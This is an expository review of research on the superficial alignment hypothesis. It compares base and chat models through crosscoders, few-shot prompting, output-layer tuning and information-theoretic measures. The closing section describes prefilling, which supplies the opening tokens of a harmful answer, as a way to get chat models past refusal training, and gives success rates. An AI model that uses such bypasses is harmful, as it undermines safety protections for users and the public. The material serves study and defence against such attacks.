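A dictionary's latents describe only part of each activation. The BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained explains a good share, 87.6%, of the variance in the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, but post-training could have made important changes in the other 12.4%. It could also have changed the model in ways the crosscoder reconstructs accurately without using any chat-specific latents.

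### Changes that leave no chat-specific latent

The simplest such change would be a constant shift, where post-training adds the same vector to the chat model's activation at every token. A crosscoder has a separate decoder bias for each model, so it can add this vector to the chat model's bias and reconstruct both models' activations using only shared latents. The shift would not affect counts of latents, because those counts don't include the biases.

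In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning produces something close to this. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning. When the researchers added a scaled-up average to the activations of a model trained to love cats, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about cats.

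An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even though it could send the models ten times as many prompts.

But the researchers found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat-tuning. They suspect the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers trained on equal amounts of ordinary text and text about the false facts, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose.

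Chat-tuning covers many subjects, so a constant shift is probably not the main thing crosscoders miss in chat models. But the researchers looked for this shift in web text, so they could have missed one that appears only in conversations. Their result is also a reason for caution about tests on planted changes, like those in *Delta-Crosscoder*, because narrow fine-tuning seems to affect activations differently from chat-tuning.

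A change can also be too small and too spread out for a dictionary to represent. Suppose a base activation has length 10, and post-training adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The new activation has length √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, so its cosine similarity with the old one is 10/10.05, or about 0.995. The change makes up about 1% of the new activation's squared length. If the activations average to zero, a dictionary that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained could leave out this change entirely, and the change would account for only about a twentieth of the unexplained variance.

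The dictionary can represent the change with one latent if the change always points in the same direction, but it could miss a change spread over many directions. Suppose the change is spread evenly over 500 perpendicular directions, and the dictionary can use 100 latents per token. Each direction then holds 0.002% of the activation's squared length, while the active latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder account for nearly 0.9% each on average. Training is therefore unlikely to assign a latent to any of these directions. Even if all 100 latents were assigned to them, they would recover only a fifth of the change.

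Measured changes are often larger than in this example. Chopra found cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.98, which correspond to a difference with 4% to 8% of the squared length. That would still fit within the 12.4% that the crosscoder leaves unexplained. But at some tokens, Galichin and colleagues found a similarity below 0.9, which means the difference has more than 20% of the squared length. A dictionary with a good score is unlikely to miss all of it.

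Shared latents can also hide a widespread change. If post-training slightly tilted the direction of every concept by adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long, the crosscoder could represent this exactly by tilting its chat decoder vectors in the same way. Every latent would still have a relative norm difference of about 0.50 and so count as shared.

Larger tilts do show up in the angle between a shared latent's two vectors. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this in their toy model by rotating the shared features. In the Claude-like models they studied, shared latents whose vectors diverged often fired only in specific contexts, unlike exclusive latents, and many responded to a single token. A count of exclusive latents may therefore leave out some of the most precise evidence of change.

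Post-training can also make the model use an existing concept somewhat more strongly while the concept's latent stays in the shared class. Minder and colleagues noticed that activations have larger norms overall in Gemma's chat model, which shifts the whole distribution of relative norm differences towards the chat side. They take this to mean that the chat model amplifies concepts it shares with the base model.

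The most awkward case is a concept that becomes active in new contexts, perhaps because post-training has linked it to another concept. Suppose a concept for caution has the same direction in both models, but on some token its strength is 3 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. If a crosscoder represents it with a shared latent whose vectors have length 1, an activation of 1.5 minimizes the total squared error. The reconstruction is then 1.5 too low for the chat model and 1.5 too high for the base model. Because the two reconstructions are identical, the difference between the models appears only in the errors.

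Finally, post-training can change layers that the dictionary doesn't cover. Attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, operates separately in each layer. If post-training changes which earlier tokens layer 20 attends to, that change doesn't affect the activations at layer 13, so a dictionary trained on layer 13 can't detect it.

An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that later layers contribute to the chat model's behavior. Researchers gradually replaced the base model's layers with the corresponding layers of the chat model. Once they had replaced half the layers, the model began to follow instructions. At early stages of the replacement, it answered the question "Who trained you?" by naming ChatGPT and OpenAI. It correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. The L1 crosscoder at layer 13 has a latent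 for questions about Gemma itself, but the correct answer seems to depend on much later layers.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents carry

Minder and colleagues tested how much the omissions up to layer 13 affect behaviour. They used 512 conversations, with requests from an existing dataset and replies from Gemma's chat model. In each test, they added the chat-side contributions of chosen latents to the base activation, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions.

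If the researchers add no latents, the base activation passes directly into the chat model's upper layers. The resulting divergence is the gap the latents have to close. To test all the latents together, the researchers replace the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's and keep the base model's reconstruction error. This closes 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each response. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders give almost identical figures.

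The reverse test, which keeps the base model's reconstruction and adds the chat model's error, worked slightly better than this over full responses but more than twice as badly over the nine early tokens.

The gap itself is more than three times as large over the early tokens as over full responses, which fits other evidence that safety training mainly affects how a response begins. This may be partly because later tokens follow text the chat model has already written. Once a reply has opened with an apology, for example, even a base model can predict much of the rest. The dictionary's failures over full responses are therefore spread across many tokens where the two models differ less.

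In a separate test, Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder into two halves. Adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens, while the other half closed 6%. The more chat-specific half is about 2% of the dictionary, so a small set of latents can have a large effect on how the chat model starts its responses.

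In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest relative norm difference did no better than those with lower values. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling did identify the important ones, which performed nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents over the early tokens. This supports the view that many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are artefacts, with evidence about behaviour as well as reconstruction.

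The contrast between 50% and 6% may be somewhat exaggerated. For the smaller sets of latents, the paper's formula adds each latent's full chat contribution to the base activation without removing the base model's contribution. If a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, the patched activation contains it at strength 1.5, which is as far from the correct value as the base activation was. Latents in the less chat-specific half are more likely to have this problem. The formula for all latents together does remove the base model's contribution, and the researchers may have done the same for the smaller sets.

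When the researchers used the chat model's activations only at template tokens, the remaining divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens, equal to or slightly better than the result for the more chat-specific half of the latents. (They excluded the first token of each response because this method would have had an unfair advantage there.)

The more chat-specific half of the latents closes 50% of the early gap and leaves a divergence of about 0.5, so the whole early gap must be about 1. The template tokens therefore close roughly half of it. The gap over full responses is less than a third as large, so a remaining divergence of 0.239 means the template tokens close only about 30% of it. The information the chat model stores at these tokens seems to matter much more at the start of a response than later on.

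Minder and colleagues repeated the main comparison for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of conversations between users and various chatbots. The pattern was similar, although Gemma had not written the chatbots' replies.

### What the percentages mean

The dictionary closes 59% of the gap, and the error closes slightly more. The two shares add up to about 120%, so the 59% can't be read as the share of post-training's effects that the dictionary captures.

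The two tests divide the difference between the chat and base activations exactly into two parts. The chat activation equals the base activation plus r plus e, where r is the difference between the two models' reconstructions and e is the difference between their errors. One test adds r and the other adds e. Their separate effects on the model's predictions don't have to sum to the effect of adding both, because the later layers and KL divergence are both nonlinear.

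For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the correct prediction. Suppose post-training moves some quantity that affects the prediction from 0 to 1, and r and e each provide half of the movement. Adding either one reduces the distance from 1 to 0.5 and the squared distance from 1 to 0.25, so each closes 75% of the KL gap and the total is 150%. If r and e affected the prediction in unrelated ways, the total would be 100%. If a later layer responded only when the quantity exceeded 0.8, neither would have any effect alone, and the total would be 0%. In this simple model, a total of 120% suggests the latents and the error partly push the predictions in the same direction.

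Adding the error can also work when post-training hasn't created anything unfamiliar. In the example of caution, the concept had strength 3 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, and the crosscoder reconstructed 1.5 for both. Swapping the reconstructions therefore changes nothing, but adding the chat model's error of 1.5 to the base model's reconstruction restores the full strength of 3. The difference between the models can thus lie entirely in the error even if the chat model is only using an old concept in a new context. Some of the behaviour that the crosscoder misses may be this kind of reuse, which supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis would expect.

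The percentages also don't measure what post-training changed in the chat model's upper layers, because even the baseline that closes 0% of the gap runs through those layers. If post-training had changed only those layers, the base and chat activations at layer 13, in the middle of the model, would be identical and there would be no gap to close. A dictionary that closed 100% of the gap would therefore capture everything relevant that post-training changed up to layer 13, but adding its latents to the base model might still not produce a chat model.

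Running the patched activations through the base model's upper layers would test this. Ward and colleagues did something similar when they added a direction to a base model's activations to make it backtrack, but it didn't backtrack at any strength they tried. The chat latents might likewise have much less effect without the chat model's upper layers to respond to them.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

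The error contains so much behaviour that post-training's changes might not be sparse, in which case no dictionary of this kind could represent them. Researchers have tested this on the same layer of the same two models by training a sparse autoencoder on the chat activation minus the base activation, so that its latents only have to represent what changed.

| Dictionary | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
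|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | about 60% | about 60% |
| Sparse autoencoder trained on differences | 88% | 30% |

A sparse dictionary can therefore capture much of what the crosscoder missed. The caution example suggests why. Subtracting the base activation from the chat activation leaves a vector of length 3 in the direction of caution, which a latent can represent directly. Everything that stayed the same cancels out, so it can't use up the limited number of active latents. The crosscoder's bias towards shared latents disappears too, because there is only one set of vectors to reconstruct.

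The new dictionary did worse on the usual measure of quality, explaining 82% of the variance in the differences, compared with 91% of the variance in the chat activations for a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model. The researchers suspect that some of the difference between the models is noise with no effect on behaviour. But the unexplained part can't all be noise, since it still closes 30% of the gap.

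In another test, the researchers used only the latents that Latent Scaling rated as fairly specific to the chat model, with ratios below 0.3 or 0.6. The crosscoder's latents closed 10% to 20% of the gap, while the difference dictionary's closed more than 40% and up to 60%. The difference dictionary had many more latents below these thresholds, so the researchers trained a much smaller version with 2,304 latents. In that version, the latents with ratios below 0.3 closed 37% of the gap, those below 0.6 closed 55%, and all 2,304 together closed 82%.

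These results show that crosscoder counts leave out much of how the chat model differs from the base model. They don't show that the missing part consists of new concepts, because a latent in a difference dictionary represents a change in activation. If post-training makes an old refusal concept active in response to more requests, the dictionary may learn a latent for that change. Latent Scaling can't identify the concept as old, because the method uses only tokens where the latent is active, and the base model may use the same concept on many other tokens.

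A good reconstruction is also possible without sparse concepts. If the differences lay mostly in a hundred or so dimensions, 100 active latents could reconstruct them well even if none matched a concept. A useful control would be to reconstruct the differences from their first 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The latents are reportedly highly interpretable, though, so at least some of what the crosscoder missed probably does consist of sparse concepts.

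### What the reconstruction error contains

Reconstruction error is a general problem for sparse dictionaries, and it occurs even in studies of a single model, which don't compare models before and after alignment. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined a large collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and found that the error is far from random.

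Multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix predicted about half of a typical error vector, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. So the dictionaries were repeatedly failing to learn some of the same directions. The size of the error was even easier to predict, and larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The rest of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear, may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was fixed. A more powerful method of choosing the active latents reduced the total error but hardly affected this part. The researchers also trained a new dictionary on each part of one dictionary's error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable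 part, and its latents were slightly less interpretable.

Both parts affect the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Engels and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' earlier suggestion that activations may have components too dense for sparse latents to capture. An example might be a signal that is weakly active on almost every token.

Engels and colleagues studied one model at a time, so their results can't show where post-training changes a model. They do show that a larger dictionary may not solve the problem. If post-training changed a direction that dictionaries tend to miss, the change would go uncounted however many latents researchers added. Such missed directions might also explain why Galichin and colleagues could not rebuild part of the refusal direction from base-model latents.

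*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the error contains things learned in fine-tuning. It tests membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The paper splits each activation into a dictionary's reconstruction and its error, and trains detectors on each part. In controlled experiments with Pythia, a family of open models, detectors did worse with the reconstruction than with the whole activation, but much of the lost signal could be recovered from the error. The error was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and dictionary, which covered six architecture families. Differences in activation length, document length and word choice did not explain the result.

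A record of which documents a model has seen goes beyond format and style. If fine-tuning leaves such records mainly in the dictionary's reconstruction error, counting latents is a poor way to test whether it taught the model anything specific. However, a detector may need only a faint trace of a document, and the model may be unable to recall or use anything from it. The result is stronger evidence about the limits of dictionaries than about how much knowledge fine-tuned models contain. If developers suppress latents to make a model forget private documents, someone else may still be able to detect that the model was trained on them.

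## Tests of the hypothesis that use no dictionary

Researchers were testing the superficial alignment hypothesis more than a year before anyone trained a crosscoder. They trained base models on very few examples, or only prompted them, and checked how closely they resembled a finished chat model. A dictionary's failure to reconstruct a change doesn't affect these tests, so they can be used to check the feature evidence. But their results depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose and how they scored the answers.

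### A thousand examples, then three

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the pairs came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new prompts.

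Human raters judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model built from the same LLaMA weights but trained on 52,000 examples. That result shows that the number of examples matters less than one might think, but the two datasets also differed in quality. In the team's smaller experiments, better and more varied examples helped, but adding more examples alone did not.

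LIMA was less good at refusing. With only 13 sensitive prompts in its training data, it responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model write a response, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama 2 7B, that token came first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Lower-ranked tokens were often words such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry", and they became rarer as the response went on. This decline agrees with the patching experiments on Gemma, where the base and chat models differed most over the first few tokens.

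The percentages overstate how much the base model behaves like an assistant. In a 200-token response, 22.3% is about 45 tokens where the base model's top choice differs from the chat model's, and after each one the test continues from the chat model's token. Counting tokens also gives "cannot" the same weight as "the". Lin and colleagues class refusals as style, along with greetings and transitions, which assumes that refusal is only a format, a disputed point.

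The researchers then tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions for an assistant and three example exchanges, totalling 1,011 tokens. OpenAI models scored responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a plain prompt and 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 4.47. With URIAL, two stronger base models outscored their chat versions, Mistral 7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama 2 70B by 4.74 to 4.67. Lin and colleagues write that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still require fine-tuning.

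In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more models, and it did worse. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
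| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Only the first two models in the table were in the original study. With URIAL, the others score no higher than those two, but their chat versions score much higher, as one would expect if post-training now does more than it used to. Part of the gap, however, arises because URIAL's examples contain only one question each, and the prompted models do worst on follow-up questions. Adding second turns to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, nearly halfway to the chat version's 7.73.

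Some of the team's other results favour the hypothesis. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples, as long as it used URIAL's sampling settings, which always pick the most likely token and discourage repetition. URIAL itself raised this only to 7.00. A prompt with example answers but no questions worked about as well as complete examples (6.94 against 6.99), as we would expect if the examples mainly convey a style.

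Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, gave base models examples along with rough hints about what a response should contain. The base models' responses were then as similar to aligned models' responses as the aligned models' responses were to each other. But the hints supply some of the content, so the result shows that a base model can write such a response with hints, not that it would without them.

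### Reasoning improves after the format has settled

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that tests like LIMA's mostly measure chatbot style. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. A preference test can therefore favour a model that solves far fewer problems, which weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis.

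The researchers also varied the number of training examples, up to 10,000. Accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, 16 times as many examples would double the accuracy. GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500.

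This is good evidence against the corollary that a small dataset is enough, at least for mathematics. It is weaker evidence against the origin claim, because a model that already reasons correctly half the time might need thousands of examples to do so reliably, even if they teach it no new reasoning steps.

One of the other results even supports the origin claim. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. It answered 32% correctly after fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing from after the cutoff. The fine-tuning data can't have supplied the answers, so the model must have become better at guessing or at using what it already knew.

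### Changing only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by changing only its output layer, the matrix that produces the next-token scores. They trained an addition to this matrix in Llama 2's base model to minimize the KL divergence between its predictions and the chat model's. Every activation still came from the base model's weights, so the modified model could not use any feature that post-training had created.

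| Test | Base model | Base model with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The altered models also matched the chat models' perfect scores on tests for toxic and harmful responses. But when the researchers fine-tuned the 7B base model on LIMA's examples, its harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1 for the chat model.

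The new output layer recovered about 58% of the improvement in mathematics, so not all reasoning requires deeper changes, but a substantial part of it apparently does. In one example, the altered model set out a bakery bill in the same orderly steps as the chat model, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

The new layer matched the chat model's predictions almost exactly over the first ten or so tokens, and less well after that. Minder and colleagues found a similar pattern with crosscoder latents, which closed more of the gap between base and chat models at the start of a response than later on. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern isn't an artifact of either one.

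The results on harmful requests are harder to reconcile with the feature evidence. Gemma's chat model has separate chat-specific latents for dangerous instructions, stereotypes and other reasons to refuse. If Llama 2 can refuse without any new features, its base model must already distinguish at least blatantly harmful requests from others. But a test made up only of harmful questions can't show whether the altered model refuses the same requests as the chat model, because a model that declined anything alarming would get a perfect score. The chat-specific latents might matter mainly for borderline requests.

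### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues first tried to study the hypothesis with sparse autoencoders. Retraining the autoencoders on the same checkpoint produced very different features, so after some months they gave up and turned to information theory.

In their framework, a task consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is:

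C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is the same quantity for programs that can also read a model's weights, θ, which don't count toward the program's length. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. A program that solved school mathematics problems from scratch would have to include a good deal of English as well as arithmetic, but with access to a language model's weights, a few lines of code and some examples might be enough.

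Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers wrote many programs and kept the best ones at each length. Some programs put examples in the model's prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them when run, and some contain finished weight changes. The model compresses any text in the program. A token that it gives a probability of 1/8 takes up log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so text to which the model assigns a high probability adds little to the program's length. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length.

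Without help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. If this was a prompting program, its code took up 3,704 bits, leaving only about 650 bits for the examples. It is very unlikely that 650 bits could teach a model mathematics it didn't already know. The program's size is stronger evidence for the origin claim than a small number of training examples, because it limits how much information the examples can have added.

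Higher scores require much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so the last six points took roughly 275 times as much information as everything before them.

The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. Olmo3-7B's best score on GSM8K after pretraining alone was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows rules such as "use only lowercase", the pretrained model needed 25 million bits for its best score, and the post-trained model again gained little beyond 10,000. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

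Post-training may also do more than that. The best score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it, and none of the programs raised the pretrained model's score to that level. But the study treats the end of SmolLM3's first pretraining stage as the end of pretraining, so some of the improvement may come from the 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training that followed.

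### What the new definition answers

The definition of task complexity includes a target score, so a task can be simple at 70% and complex at 80%. A model can therefore keep improving with more data even if it needs little information to reach a good score. This is a fair reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short a program or how high a score should count as superficial, and they don't choose a threshold.

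They reply to Chen and colleagues that superficial changes don't have to be confined to the output layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the programs were long and the scores poor. An output layer is large because it has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits per number. A prompt of a few hundred bits can affect the computation in every layer, so a change that contains little information can still affect layers deep in the network. This argument seems right about size, but it doesn't undermine Chen and colleagues' finding that some of the chat model's mathematical ability depends on changes before the output layer.

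Neither reply addresses the content claim, which the new definition leaves out. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Few people would call translation into French a matter of format, but this adaptation is superficial under the new definition.

Every measurement is an upper bound, and some are probably very loose. SmolLM3 reached its best pretrained score on GSM8K only with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, about enough to store a new 16-bit value for each of its weights. In principle, a program of about 3 × 10⁷ bits, more than a thousand times shorter, could contain the training data and repeat the same training. The researchers also can't estimate how complex the tasks are without a model, so they can't measure how much information the model contains about them.

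The sharp fall in complexity after post-training may also partly reflect training for the particular tests used. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval.

### Converting the feature count into bits

For a rough comparison, one can express the chat-only latents in the same unit. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 134 of them, each with a chat decoder vector of 2,304 numbers. At 16 bits per number, they come to:

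134 × 2,304 × 16 = 4,939,776 bits, or about 617 kilobytes

This total is an illustration, not a measurement from any study. It is close to the 5 million bits that Olmo3-7B needed on GSM8K, but the two quantities are different and the similarity is a coincidence. Storing each number in 4 bits would reduce the total to about 154 kilobytes, and using the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents would raise it to 14.6 megabytes.

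More importantly, these 617 kilobytes are not a program that turns Gemma's base model into its chat model. They leave out the encoder, whose vectors for both models would triple the size. Even with the encoder, the program wouldn't work, because the encoder also needs the chat model's activations, which aren't available when starting from the base model. The program would also lack post-training's changes to the shared latents, the reconstruction error and the upper layers. So the conversion gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information post-training added, whereas the 4,358-bit program runs.

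### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Reasoning models are the hardest test of the origin claim. They have often had long reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In a typical setup, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably.

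Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in 100 attempts, so its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate from 1% to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises to 45%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can now solve only one of them.

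*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the usual source for the sceptical view. As summarised in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), it found that standard reinforcement learning often improves pass@1 but doesn't expand, and sometimes narrows, the set of problems a model can solve in many attempts. This is to be expected because if none of the model's attempts at a problem is correct, there is nothing to reward, so the problems that most require a new way of reasoning provide no training signal.

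The curriculum paper accepts this as a limit on the standard method, but its title shows that the authors think a better choice of training problems can overcome it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites other studies in which pass@k did improve substantially. It argues that reinforcement learning strengthens small steps the model can already perform, until the model can combine them into solutions that the base model never produced.

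For example, suppose a problem has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would succeed about 21% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, so whether reinforcement learning added a capability depends on whether "capability" means doing the individual steps or solving the whole problem.

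A high pass@k is convincing only if someone has checked the reasoning as well as the answer, because a base model may get the right answer by luck if it has enough attempts. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) state their position in their title, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Their position fits the backtracking experiment, in which the base model had the relevant direction but didn't act on it. Whether it supports the hypothesis depends on how much of reasoning is knowing when to do what, which may be most of it.

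Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated Lin and colleagues' token test on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared it with much smaller models that had not been trained for reasoning. Disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Disagreement between an ordinary chat model and its base model fell and stayed low. Size is probably not the main cause of the reasoning model's disagreement with the smaller models, because a small reasoning model agreed closely with it throughout.

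Most of the disagreements came at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". These seemingly stylistic words also determine what the model does next. When Li and colleagues used the large model to begin sentences and a weaker model to finish them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four benchmarks.

The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution of reinforcement learning as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". A few decisions can make a large difference. If a solution depends on five choices and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 100,000 attempts. A model that has learned to make those five choices correctly may differ from its base model on only five tokens in a 1,000-token solution. Counting the tokens that differ would make the change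 look tiny, even though pass@1 would rise enormously.

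## How deep and how removable alignment is

A chat model can differ from its base model on only a few tokens and still behave very differently, so a change that is shallow by one measure may be deep by another. People who call alignment shallow may mean that it affects only the first few tokens of a response, changes only a few layers, occupies few directions or weights, or works only for requests like those in the training examples. How easily someone can remove alignment is a separate question. Most of the research concerns refusal, which is easy to test and is the part of alignment that people most often try to remove.

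### How many tokens alignment affects

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow if it changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. They gave the Llama 2 7B base model 330 harmful requests to test how little a base model needs to refuse. It gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers began each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

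Both models had evidently learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, as the origin claim predicts. But the researchers supplied the start of the refusal for every request, so the experiment does not test which requests the models would refuse on their own.

A shallow change can make harmful responses very rare because the probability of a whole response is a product:

P(response) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

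Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer half the time and, once it has started, finishes it 90% of the time, so it gives a harmful answer 45% of the time. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.09%. But if someone writes the first token for the model, which is called prefilling, it again gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B's chat model gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

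Qi and colleagues think ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write example responses don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening to learn from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops this into a theory. Base models tend to continue whichever kind of response they have begun, so training can shift the first few tokens towards refusal and leave the rest of the response to this tendency.

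To remedy this, Qi and colleagues further trained the chat model on 256 examples that included responses that begin harmfully, then break off and refuse. When given five tokens of a harmful answer, the model then responded harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model remained almost as helpful on ordinary requests.

The remedy works less well further into a response. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave 500 tokens of a harmful answer to a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary chat model almost never refused. In Qi and colleagues' examples, the switch to refusal came within the first 100 tokens, so models trained this way may learn to recover only near the start.

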